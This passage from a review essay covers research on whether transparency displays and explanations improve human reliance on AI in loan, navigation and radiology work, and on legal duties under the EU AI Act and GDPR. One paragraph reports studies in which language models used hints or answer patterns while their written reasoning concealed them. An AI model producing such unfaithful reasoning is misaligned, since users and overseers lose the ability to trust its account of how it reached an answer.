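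But students with the chart still accepted 27% of the wrong recommendations, hardly fewer than without it. They may have used the chart to replace their own calculation rather than to check the system's. That would explain why they were faster without catching more errors.

People seem to check more carefully when they expect mistakes. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) told participants how reliable a system was before they used it. According to the later paper by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, greater transparency helped participants reject wrong advice from the less reliable system, but not from the more reliable one. As Chen and colleagues had hoped, participants trusted the more reliable system more (an average of 3.14, compared with 2.30 for the less reliable one), and greater transparency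 by itself did not raise their trust.

### Workload, clutter and small samples

Chen and colleagues expected more information to increase the operator's workload, but thought a display could offset this by doing some of the operator's calculations. Gegoff and colleagues' results fit the second idea. With high transparency, participants took 13.5 seconds to make a correct decision and rated their workload at 53 out of 100, compared with 18.0 seconds and 58 with medium transparency. The navigators needed longer to understand the system when they saw its reasoning, perhaps because the display gave them more to interpret without doing any of their work. Whether transparency slows people down may therefore depend on whether the display takes over some of their work or adds to it.

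Tatasciore and colleagues also report from earlier work that transparency did not protect people's decisions from the effects of tight deadlines or simultaneous tasks. This pressure may be greater for a supervisor watching six vessels and answering the phone than for a student watching one screen in a laboratory.

Showing uncertainty may add the most clutter. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that an interface for managing unmanned vehicles seemed less usable when it showed uncertainty, even though operators performed better. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), Chen, Barnes and colleagues found that adding uncertainty did not raise trust any further. Neither result is a reason to leave uncertainty out, because operators may need a reminder that a weather report is old even if they dislike seeing it. However, designers can put too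 much information into one symbol. Chen's 2014 report describes an icon that combined five kinds of evidence about how far to trust a system, and warns that users may forget what the combinations mean or confuse two that look almost the same.

The evidence from specialists is limited. Even if each navigator used all four displays, a study of 34 people would usually fail to detect a workload change of about 0.2 standard deviations, the size found in Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's experiment. The navigators' result therefore makes a large increase in workload unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. The student experiments are more precise, but the students had about 20 minutes of instruction and 20 practice missions, and a wrong choice cost them part of a small bonus. Neither kind of study shows how experienced supervisors behave after months with a system that is nearly always right.

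### Choosing to see less

In part of the 2025 experiments, participants could choose between the low- and high-transparency displays for each mission. They chose the high-transparency display for only about 41% of missions, even though it took no extra time to load, and a fifth of the 161 participants never chose it. Most of Hüholt's participants asked for an explanation, but they faced a single case and had to wait anyway. Participants in the 2025 experiments had 50 missions in a row and could finish each one as soon as they decided.

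Participants chose the detailed display more often for missions they considered difficult. In the first experiment, they also knew which missions would cost them more of their bonus if they were wrong. They chose the detailed display for 40% of these missions and 37% of the others, which was not a reliable difference. Being able to choose did not make their decisions more accurate than they were with either fixed display.

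### Responsibility without a measure

These studies cover performance, awareness, trust, workload, usability and response time, but none lists responsibility among its measures. Researchers did not ask the navigators, for example, whether they would take responsibility for a collision that the system had failed to avoid. More recent work such as *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), a US Army report on workload, awareness and trust, also omits responsibility.

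Verhagen's firefighting experiment is the closest substitute for a test that separates Level 2 information (reasoning) from Level 3 (projected outcomes). His chart of features was Level 2 information, while the consequences that led people to take decisions back from the robot resembled Level 3. The vehicle experiments cannot show whether the same distinction affects reliance, because their high-transparency display added both at once.

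Better information could still change what it is fair to expect of an operator. If her map shows rain that is missing from the system's chart, she can no longer say she had no way of discovering the error. Yet the students in Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's study caught hardly any more errors with such a chart than without one. Installing one could therefore shift blame to operators without helping them, as the forty-page document could at the bank. Before blaming anyone, an employer should at least find out how long a trained operator needs to spot the missing symbol and whether the job allows that much time.

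## Whether explanations of predictions and answers improve reliance

A loan officer cannot tell from the score alone whether it is wrong, so a bank that wants her to catch the system's mistakes has to give her something else to check, such as the factors behind the score or the records of similar borrowers.

### What each kind of explanation lets a user check

An explanation can cover a single decision ("local") or the model as a whole ("global"). *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, by Cau and Spano, compares the two kinds in loan approval and hiring. A local explanation might show that changing trades three times lowered the roofer's score by 40 points, while a global one might show that changes of trade strongly affect everyone's score.

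Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, illustrate four kinds of local explanation with the case of Jane, a retiree whose bank refuses her a loan to renovate her home. A complete explanation would list all the causes of the refusal. A counterfactual one would describe a change in her circumstances that would have led to approval. A contrastive one would compare her with somebody who got a loan, or with herself at a time when she would have got one, and a case-based one would compare her with other people the bank refused. Ahn and Alikhani found that laypeople did not generally prefer contrastive explanations or find them easiest to understand, although many researchers consider them the most natural for people. The value of contrastive explanations depended on the person and the situation.

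Those participants judged explanations from Jane's position as the applicant. The officer has to decide whether the system is right, so she needs something she can check. She may also ask a language model, for instance, whether the bank accepts two years of tax returns instead of payslips. The table gives an example of each kind of explanation she might see.

| What she sees | What she can check | What she still doesn't know |
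|---|---|---|
| Feature weights: "three changes of trade, −40 points" | Whether the roofer's file shows three changes | Whether changing trades really makes people miss payments |
| Examples: five past borrowers the system treats as similar | Whether any of them was self-employed | Whether the system has overlooked more relevant borrowers |
| Confidence: "70% sure" | Which files deserve the most time | What might be wrong with this one |
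| Source: a link to a page of the lending manual | Whether the page states the rule | Whether another page makes an exception |
| Written reasoning: a paragraph leading to the answer | Whether the facts are true and the steps follow | Whether those steps produced the answer |

If the system cites the manual, the officer can read it herself without relying on the model. The system's confidence gives her nothing to look up, but it can still save her time if the system is usually less confident when it is wrong.

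### Pricing flats with a visible formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran one of the most thorough tests of whether seeing inside a model helps. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a simple model. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, and only some participants could see its formula. The two-fact formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. All participants saw the same flats with the same predicted prices, so any difference between groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

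In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and then estimated the prices of twelve more. A comparison group had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each flat, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the formula of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. They reported slightly more confidence in their model than people who had the eight-fact model without its formula, but they followed it no more closely (p = 0.5). Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary flats.

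The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made the prediction far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, may also have contributed, because participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their own estimate. Those with the formula had correctly guessed that the model would predict a high figure, while those without it had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

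The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step. People who saw the formula still corrected the model less, so anchoring on their own guess cannot fully explain this. Some participants also saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which improved their estimates. Among them, the formula no longer made a reliable difference.

The formula did contain the information people needed, since anyone who thinks about $350,000 per bathroom can work out which flats the model will misprice. The researchers used it this way to design their odd flats. A visible formula may therefore be more useful to someone looking for a model's weaknesses than to someone working through many cases. At the bank, an auditor with a week to study the formula might discover how the system uses postcodes. The officer, who has 60 files a day, would probably get more from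 an on-screen warning that the system was trained on very few self-employed roofers.

### When the user and the system are equally good

By 2020, several studies had reported that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much better than the people using it. When the AI is much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they understand nothing. In one study, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI's help. The AI alone recognised them 87% of the time, so people would have done better still by copying it.

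Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online, and each condition ended up with about 100. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The AI judged 84% of the reviews correctly and answered 65% of the law school questions correctly. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the questions.

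For the beer reviews, the results were as follows.

| Who decided | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| The AI alone | 84% |
| People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw an explanation of the recommendation | 88% |

In all three tasks, people and the AI did better together than either did alone, which is unusual, but explanations did not improve their joint performance further. With beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out. With book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes about books and learned to rely on it less.

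Their figures also show why explanations have trouble improving on a confidence score. The AI made eight mistakes in 50 beer reviews, and seven of them were among the 25 reviews it was less confident about. A user with limited time could check only those 25 and still see all but one of the mistakes. However, the researchers had to adjust the model's raw confidence scores because the scores did not match how often it was right. A bank should not assume that a developer's confidence percentages match how often its model is right.

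The researchers also showed people arguments for both answers whenever the AI was less confident. This made people less likely to agree with the AI in those cases, but overall accuracy did not improve. Because 18 of those 25 recommendations were right, people need to know which ones to reject rather than just be more suspicious of them all.

Participants liked some of the explanations anyway. For the beer reviews, 57% of people who saw only the AI's confidence called its help useful, compared with 70% of those who saw explanations written by one of the researchers, with arguments for both answers when the AI was unsure. The second group was not reliably more accurate than the first.

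### Convincing explanations that are not faithful

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, but it can evidently persuade people without being faithful. The arguments that accompanied the law school questions had nothing to do with the AI's calculations. One of the researchers shortened the explanations of the correct answers from a test-preparation book, then invented a plausible argument in the same style for each wrong answer. When the AI recommended a wrong answer, participants who read the argument for it were more likely to get the question wrong than people who saw no argument.

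Explanations that a program derives from a model are closer to how the model works, but they can also mislead. In some conditions, Bansal and colleagues used a method called LIME to choose the highlighted words. LIME derives its explanations from a simpler model, much as Baum and colleagues proposed for Herbert's system. If the simpler model matches the original poorly, the officer may read that late payments lowered the roofer's score when most of the reduction came from the postcode.

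The reasoning that a language model writes alongside its answer has the same problem. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, and their written reasoning did not mention the pattern. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found in 2025 that newer models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, also often used a hint in a question without mentioning it. How often this happens differs between models, and a user cannot tell from a single answer whether it has happened.

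Unfaithful reasoning is sometimes good enough. If the language model supports its answer about tax returns with an argument from clause 14 of the manual, the officer can read clause 14 and check the argument. If the argument is sound, so is the answer, however the model reached it. Faithfulness matters when someone asks about the system itself. The roofer may want to know whether his postcode counted against him, and even an excellent argument for refusing him would not settle this if it never mentioned postcodes. Baum and colleagues wanted explanations to let Herbert know whether he was discriminating, and an unfaithful explanation is worse than none for that purpose.

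### Explanations written by language models

A language model can also explain the output of another system. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts designed to explain a model's predictions, with and without a written explanation from a language model. The written explanations raised their trust ratings by about 0.26 points, and nearly all of that increase (0.24) was associated with higher ratings of their own understanding of the charts.

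Perceived understanding can differ from actual understanding, as people found when they tried to explain how a judge thinks. The evidence that understanding leads to trust is also a correlation between two ratings, like the links in the car-price study by Matschak and colleagues. The language model may add further errors by misdescribing a chart that only approximates the first model.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested reliance more directly in 2025. They gave 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions, some of them answered wrongly, and varied what accompanied each answer. People relied more on both right and wrong answers when the model gave supporting details. They relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its supporting details contradicted one another. Fluent supporting details only give users more of the model's own text, but users can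 notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, and they can consult a cited source.

### Making mistakes cheaper to catch

An explanation is most likely to improve reliance if it makes a mistake quicker to find. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the bank's system has recorded a wrong fact in one file out of every 50. If the officer has to phone each applicant and go through his papers to check, which takes half an hour, she will spend 25 hours for every mistake she finds. If her screen lists the facts behind each score and she can compare them with the file in two minutes, she will spend 100 minutes. Most officers would not do the half-hour checks, but some might do the two-minute ones.

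The list makes only some mistakes easier to find. The officer could use it to spot a wrong fact about the roofer's job, but not a mistaken penalty for changing trades, because the roofer did change trades and the officer cannot see how other tradespeople repaid their loans. The formula for the flats had a similar limit. It showed how much a bathroom added to the price, but people still had to notice the three bathrooms and recognize the problem themselves.

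More explanation can also make checking harder. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review that covers 20 papers on explanations, describes benefits in complex visual tasks, where coloured maps showed which parts of an image had influenced the AI. But it describes other studies in which explanations slowed people down or increased their mental effort, particularly when they saw several kinds of explanation at once.

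Users might also learn from experience which explanations tend to accompany mistakes, but only if they find out afterwards whether the system was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed earlier studies of people working with AI. Explanations were associated with better results where participants received such feedback, and with worse results where they did not. Feedback may not be the cause, since the studies also differed in other ways. Bansal and colleagues' participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, yet explanations did not help them. Still, the pattern is discouraging for lenders, who seldom find out whether the people they refuse would have repaid.

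### Answering before seeing the recommendation

Matschak and colleagues recommended that users record their own judgement first, but did not test this. The third flat-price experiment came closer to testing it. Its 1,000 participants estimated the prices of all twelve flats before they heard of the model, then went through the flats again with its predictions. This time, people who saw the formula were as good at correcting the model's mistakes as people who did not. They may have been more likely to remember the strange flat because they had already studied each one.

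This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the experiment also differed from the earlier ones in other ways. Participants practised on three flats instead of ten, did so without the model, and did not have to guess its predictions.

Because people gave their own estimate first, the researchers could also measure how far they then moved towards the model's prediction. This measure, called weight of advice, is the change in a person's estimate divided by the distance between her first estimate and the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved half the distance, so her weight of advice is 0.5. People who saw the two-fact formula did not move reliably further than people who had the eight-fact model and no formula. Labelling the black box a "model" or a "human expert" made no difference either.

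Answering a question before seeing an AI's advice does not protect people from bad advice if they give up their own answer too easily. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people 20 questions each about suitable meals for someone with diabetes. Participants answered each question alone, then again after seeing the AI's answer, and some of their answers changed.

| First answer and second answer | AI right | AI wrong |
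|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 1,131 | 109 |
| Right, then wrong | 62 | 94 |
| Wrong, then right | 200 | 19 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 281 | 264 |

When the AI was wrong, people's first answers were correct 203 times, and they abandoned 94 of those answers (46%). When the AI was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 mistakes (42%). So they gave up correct answers about as readily as wrong ones. Their overall accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%, while the AI was right 77.5% of the time. Everyone in the study answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the study cannot show whether they would have done even worse without that step.

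Participants then saw the AI's answer again with one of six aids. Accuracy improved significantly when people saw the AI's confidence level (p = 0.004), but not when the AI asked them questions that prompted reflection (p = 0.30). Only 18 people used each aid, and a significant result for one aid but not another does not show that the first works better. Chen and colleagues suggest that the questions may have required too much effort, which is a risk with any measure that makes people think harder.

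Requiring the officer to decide every file herself before she sees the score would also save the bank none of her time. The bank could ask her to do this only for a random sample, or only for applicants for whom the system's prediction is uncertain.

### Who can judge an explanation

The officer can use an explanation to challenge the system's decision only if she has relevant knowledge that the system lacks. If she has spent twenty years lending to builders, she may know that they often switch between roofing and general building as the work comes in, and that switching is weak evidence of whether they will repay. A new colleague who reads "three changes of trade" may just think it sounds bad.

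*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), an experiment on loan approval, supports the same conclusion. Participants rated their trust in a system at 2.98 out of 5 when it gave no explanation, 3.51 with a basic one, 3.87 with one adapted to the context and 4.22 with an interactive one. The presence of an explanation influenced novices most. Experts' trust depended more on the quality of the system, which is a better basis for trust. The results are preliminary and cover only trust ratings, not whether participants approved the right loans.

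People with less knowledge may also gain the most from explanations. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* describes research by Wysocki and others in which explanations supported less experienced clinical staff and helped with ambiguous cases. They also warned that explanations could lead staff to see what they already expected, or to rely too much on a system whose limitations were unclear. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology reports*, laypeople's final judgements matched the experts' more often when an explanation came with the AI's prediction. But this result is based on the majority's answer to each question, which can be right even if many individuals are wrong.

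These findings are compatible if explanations help in two ways. A correct explanation can teach a beginner something about the case, and an explanation can also give an expert grounds for rejecting a wrong recommendation. A beginner who receives a wrong explanation gets neither benefit and is the least likely to notice that it is wrong.

### When people want to know why

Even a user who could judge an explanation may not want one. Researchers from Pennsylvania State University and elsewhere built a fake dating site to find out when people want explanations, and Penn State's *To explain or not?* summarises the results. The 227 single participants answered questions about themselves and the partners they wanted. The site told them that it normally found five "Top Picks", then gave them two, five or ten. They could ask for more information about their results before rating how much they trusted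 the system.

Participants who received the promised five trusted the site without an explanation. Those who received ten trusted it more after a brief explanation, though the researchers had expected the pleasant surprise to satisfy them. Those who received only two needed a more detailed explanation.

People seem to ask why when a result surprises them, and Hüholt's participants were likewise less interested in an explanation when the AI agreed with them. At the bank, the roofer hoped for a loan and wants to know exactly why he didn't get one, but the officer sees refusals all day and may not be curious about one that looks like the others. The bank therefore cannot rely on the officer's curiosity to decide which refusals need an explanation.

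Describing a system as transparent may have little effect either. Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions*, told 240 people about an imaginary app that gives sleep advice. Participants were no more willing to share their health data with the app when its AI was described as transparent than when it was described as a black box. They had not yet received any advice that might have made them wonder how the app worked.

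### Effects on trust

Explanations raise trust on average, but only a little. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust. Squaring that correlation gives the share of the variation in trust that explainability accounts for, about 4%.

In 2020, Schmidt, Biessmann and Teubner gave people a tool that classified texts, varied the information they received with its predictions, and found that transparency can lower trust. Lower trust is reasonable if the transparency reveals a real fault. A designer who wants explanations to increase trust whatever they reveal is using them more to promote the tool than to inform people about it.

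### Effects on total reliance

It is less certain that explanations make people follow a system more often. In the experiments by Bansal and by Kim, arguments supporting the recommended answer made it look better, and people followed the system more often. Showing people the formula for flat prices, which contained no such argument, did not bring their estimates for ordinary flats closer to the model's.

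*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* reports a survey of 342 AI users in South Korea about the systems they use. Those who found a system more explainable tended to report understanding it better, which went with more trust and, in turn, more reliance. Surveys cannot settle whether explanations improve reliance, however, because daily use may equally lead people to see a system as clear.

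### Effects on appropriate reliance

There is little evidence that explanations generally make people's reliance more appropriate. Haag (2026) pooled studies of AI recommendations that came with explanations in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. People who received explained recommendations performed better than people without any support, but hardly better than people who received the AI's recommendation alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even the small benefit may be an overestimate. The type of explanation made no significant difference across studies. Some types may still work better for certain tasks, because the research covers very different kinds of work. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies with tasks ranging from predicting whether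 defendants will reoffend to guessing what imaginary aliens like to eat.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), the largest recent meta-analysis, covers people working with AI in general, with or without explanations. It combined 1,955 results and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, had found a similar advantage of 0.64 and a similar shortfall of 0.23. Results varied greatly between studies, so the averages do not predict what will happen at any particular bank.

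That variation depends partly on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Vaccaro and colleagues found that working together helped more when people were better than the AI to begin with, and that human involvement often made results worse when the AI was better. If the bank's system is more accurate than the officer, her review could easily increase the number of wrong decisions, with or without explanations. The bank would then need a reason other than accuracy to require her signature.

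## Professionals and legal duties when the system stays opaque

A radiologist has to sign her diagnosis whether or not she understands the software that helped with it. If she misses a cancer, the patient, the hospital and perhaps a court will ask her why. Participants in most experiments can give a low rating on a questionnaire and leave, but she has to use the opaque tool in a way she can defend afterwards. The law affects how much information she has to do this.

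### Three radiology departments

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. Starting in January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours watching the radiologists work and took notes on over 1,000 cases. Three departments used AI tools: one to find lung cancer on CT scans, one to find breast cancer on mammograms, and one to estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays. In all three, radiologists reached their own judgement first and then looked at the tool's result. The cancer tools marked spots on the image and the bone-age tool gave an age, but none gave reasons.

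In published tests, the tools had performed about as well as specialists. At the hospital, however, their results differed from the radiologists' judgments in most cases, which left the radiologists less sure of themselves. One breast radiologist could not see why the tool had marked some calcium deposits but not others that looked identical to her.

The breast radiologists usually glanced at the marks and dismissed them. The bone-age radiologists looked again at the same X-ray and reference book but rarely changed their minds. Only the lung radiologists regularly used the results. When one of them saw three marks he had not expected, he examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his findings.

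The lung radiologists managed this without any explanation from the tool. They zoomed in on the marked spot, changed the contrast and compared older scans. They also scrolled through neighbouring slices to see whether a white circle continued, as a blood vessel would, or ended abruptly like a nodule. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation", although the radiologists were examining the scan rather than the tool. They used the mark to decide where to look and their own expertise to judge what was there, so they could take responsibility for the diagnosis without being able to vouch for the tool.

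### Why the other departments ignored the results

Time was probably one reason. A breast radiologist assessed over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. Her hardest task was deciding whether an abnormality was malignant, and a mark without an explanation helped little with that. The lung radiologists were also busy, but they worried constantly about missing nodules hidden behind ribs, so they valued a second search.

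The bone-age radiologists had very little to check the tool's estimate against. They had a single X-ray, whereas a CT scan provides many images that a radiologist can view from different angles. The tool also reported ages such as 11 years and 8 months, while their reference book had only one picture per year of age. One radiologist said that if anybody asked her how she knew it was 11 years and 8 months, she wouldn't really know. Her reluctance to adopt a figure she could not defend is an everyday example of the worry about responsibility and knowledge.

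An explanation might have helped her. Lebovitz and colleagues learned that the bone-age tool's developers could have produced a map of the areas that mattered most to each result, but the hospital had not installed this feature. Her colleagues wondered whether the tool relied on the wrist bones, which they would have given less weight, and a map could have shown them. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that medical AI should let doctors understand how it arrived at a recommendation, so that they can decide whether to change their own view. Doctors can sometimes do this without an explanation if they have enough other evidence, as those in the lung department did. The loan officer's position is closer to that of the bone-age radiologists, since the file is her only evidence.

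The study cannot show which of these differences mattered, because the departments differed in several ways. It also cannot show that the lung radiologists made better diagnoses, since the researchers did not know how most patients fared. The breast radiologists may have been right to ignore so many marks, but they may also have missed useful information from the tool. In one case, a radiologist recalled a patient because of a spot the tool had not marked, and a colleague who saw the new images judged the spot benign.

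All three departments already followed the advice to decide before seeing the AI's answer. This may have protected them from copying its mistakes, but in two departments the tool had hardly any influence. The physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar have since proposed a clearer division of labour between radiologists and AI, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). That could spare radiologists some of these unexplained disagreements, but if AI reads some scans alone, no radiologist will know enough about those scans to answer for them.

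### How other people judge the doctor

The radiologists did not expect using the tool to make them less responsible. One told Lebovitz and colleagues, "at the end of the day, you're still responsible". Malpractice law broadly supports her view. Courts usually compare a doctor's conduct with what a competent doctor would have done in the same situation, and the hospital may also have to pay. Following an AI's advice is not a defence in itself, though it may be part of what a competent doctor would do.

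Evidence suggests that jurors' judgments of doctors who use AI depend on what the AI recommends and whether the doctor follows it. In a 2021 experiment by the legal scholars Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, about 2,000 American adults judged a doctor who had harmed a patient after receiving advice from an AI. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more reasonable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it, but rejecting advice to provide unusual care gave the doctor no similar protection.

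In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked participants acting as jurors to read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had spotted the problem than if the AI had missed it too. The breast radiologists therefore have reason to worry that any mark they dismiss could later become evidence against them, even if nearly all the tool's marks are false alarms. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient toward the radiologist, at least in the brain bleed case, so clinicians can use a tool's error rates in court as well as in their daily work.

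In two experiments with 200 people each, participants expected both AI and humans to justify themselves (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*). The experiments described bail decisions in which either an AI or a human had advised the judge or made the decision. Participants blamed AI and humans to a similar extent, but gave humans more of the responsibility for carrying out and overseeing the task. If an opaque tool cannot supply a justification, people will probably expect one from the person who used it.

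### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. This protects the technology's reputation and the organisations behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve was shut, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to shut it. The operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of emergency water. Much of the blame fell on them, although the panel's design had made their mistakes much easier to make.

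Opacity makes such treatment more likely because people can see the human but not the causes inside the system. The roofer can read the bank officer's name at the bottom of the letter but cannot see who chose the training data. Both the bank and the developer can point out that a person made the final decision.

However, not everyone who works with an opaque system is in a moral crumple zone. The lung radiologists could examine a scan, overrule the tool and explain why, so it is fair to expect them to answer for what they reported. An officer who can only click "confirm" has no such power. She is in the crumple zone because she gets more blame than her influence justifies. Giving her a choice that isn't real would make matters worse, since the bank could then say that she had agreed.

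### Whom each rule informs

Legal rules can reduce this unfairness by giving the signer more information about the system before she decides, by helping the person affected to object, or by helping a court work out who was at fault.

| Rule | Who gets the information | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | The organisation using the system and, through it, the person who signs | Before the decision |
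| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | After the decision, on request |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15 | The person affected | On request, usually after the decision |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | The injured person and the court | After the harm, in a lawsuit |
| Disclosure of documents in American lawsuits | The opposing side and, if needed, the court | After someone has sued |

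Courts sometimes use opaque tools too. Chesterman describes an American case about COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. The trial judge had ruled out probation because of the defendant's high score. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence because other factors supported it and the score had not been decisive. But it required future scores to come with a written warning that the software is proprietary and has limited accuracy. The warning reaches judges when they need it, but it gives them very little information, since knowing that a score may be wrong does not help them identify which scores are wrong.

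### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as "high-risk". Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. When a bank uses such a system, the deployer is the bank, not the loan officer.

Under Article 13, the provider must give the deployer instructions that state the system's purpose, how accurate it is and when it is known to create risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how well it performs for particular groups of people. The text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya also lists, where relevant, an explanation of how to collect and interpret the system's logs. For the bank, this could mean learning the error rates for self-employed applicants. That would reduce the information gap between the bank and the developer,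 but Article 13 does not itself ensure that the officer sees those figures.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard the output or stop the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A bank that forbade its officers to overrule a score would have trouble claiming that it had given them that authority.

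*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the Act's aim for human oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. The overseer is therefore supposed to catch the mistakes that remain after the developer has checked the data and tested the model. Those may well be the hardest to notice, which would limit what an overseer can achieve.

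Article 14 also requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness seems a weak remedy, since the students in the vehicle experiments knew that the software was often wrong and still accepted many of its mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier object in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a developer's training on automation bias will not give a bank officer more time for each file, because the bank decides how many she must close each day.

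None of this is binding yet for the bank's system. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The National Law Review reports that it moved the date for credit assessment and other stand-alone uses to 2 December 2027. Systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also clarifies the grace period for older systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In general, a system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. The bank could therefore keep its present scoring system for years without giving the officer any of this information.

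### A right to an explanation

European data protection law already covers automated decisions, and it favours the person affected over the professional who uses the system. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

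The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The information she received even suggested that her credit was very good.

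An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK needed the mathematical formula and the values it had assigned to her. He also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the formula and values. The Court of Justice instead held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not satisfy this requirement, and neither would a detailed description of every step. But the company still had to explain the system, however complex it was.

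The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, such as telling the roofer how much different data about him would have changed his score. He must also be able to understand which of his personal data the system used, so the bank could not leave out the postcode if it had counted against him. The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out explanations that misrepresent how the system reached its result, which could be a problem for explanations drawn from a simpler substitute model.

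Companies can't refuse to explain an automated decision simply by claiming a trade secret. If Dun & Bradstreet believed that an explanation would reveal one, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which would then weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right of access. Austrian law generally denied access in such cases, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

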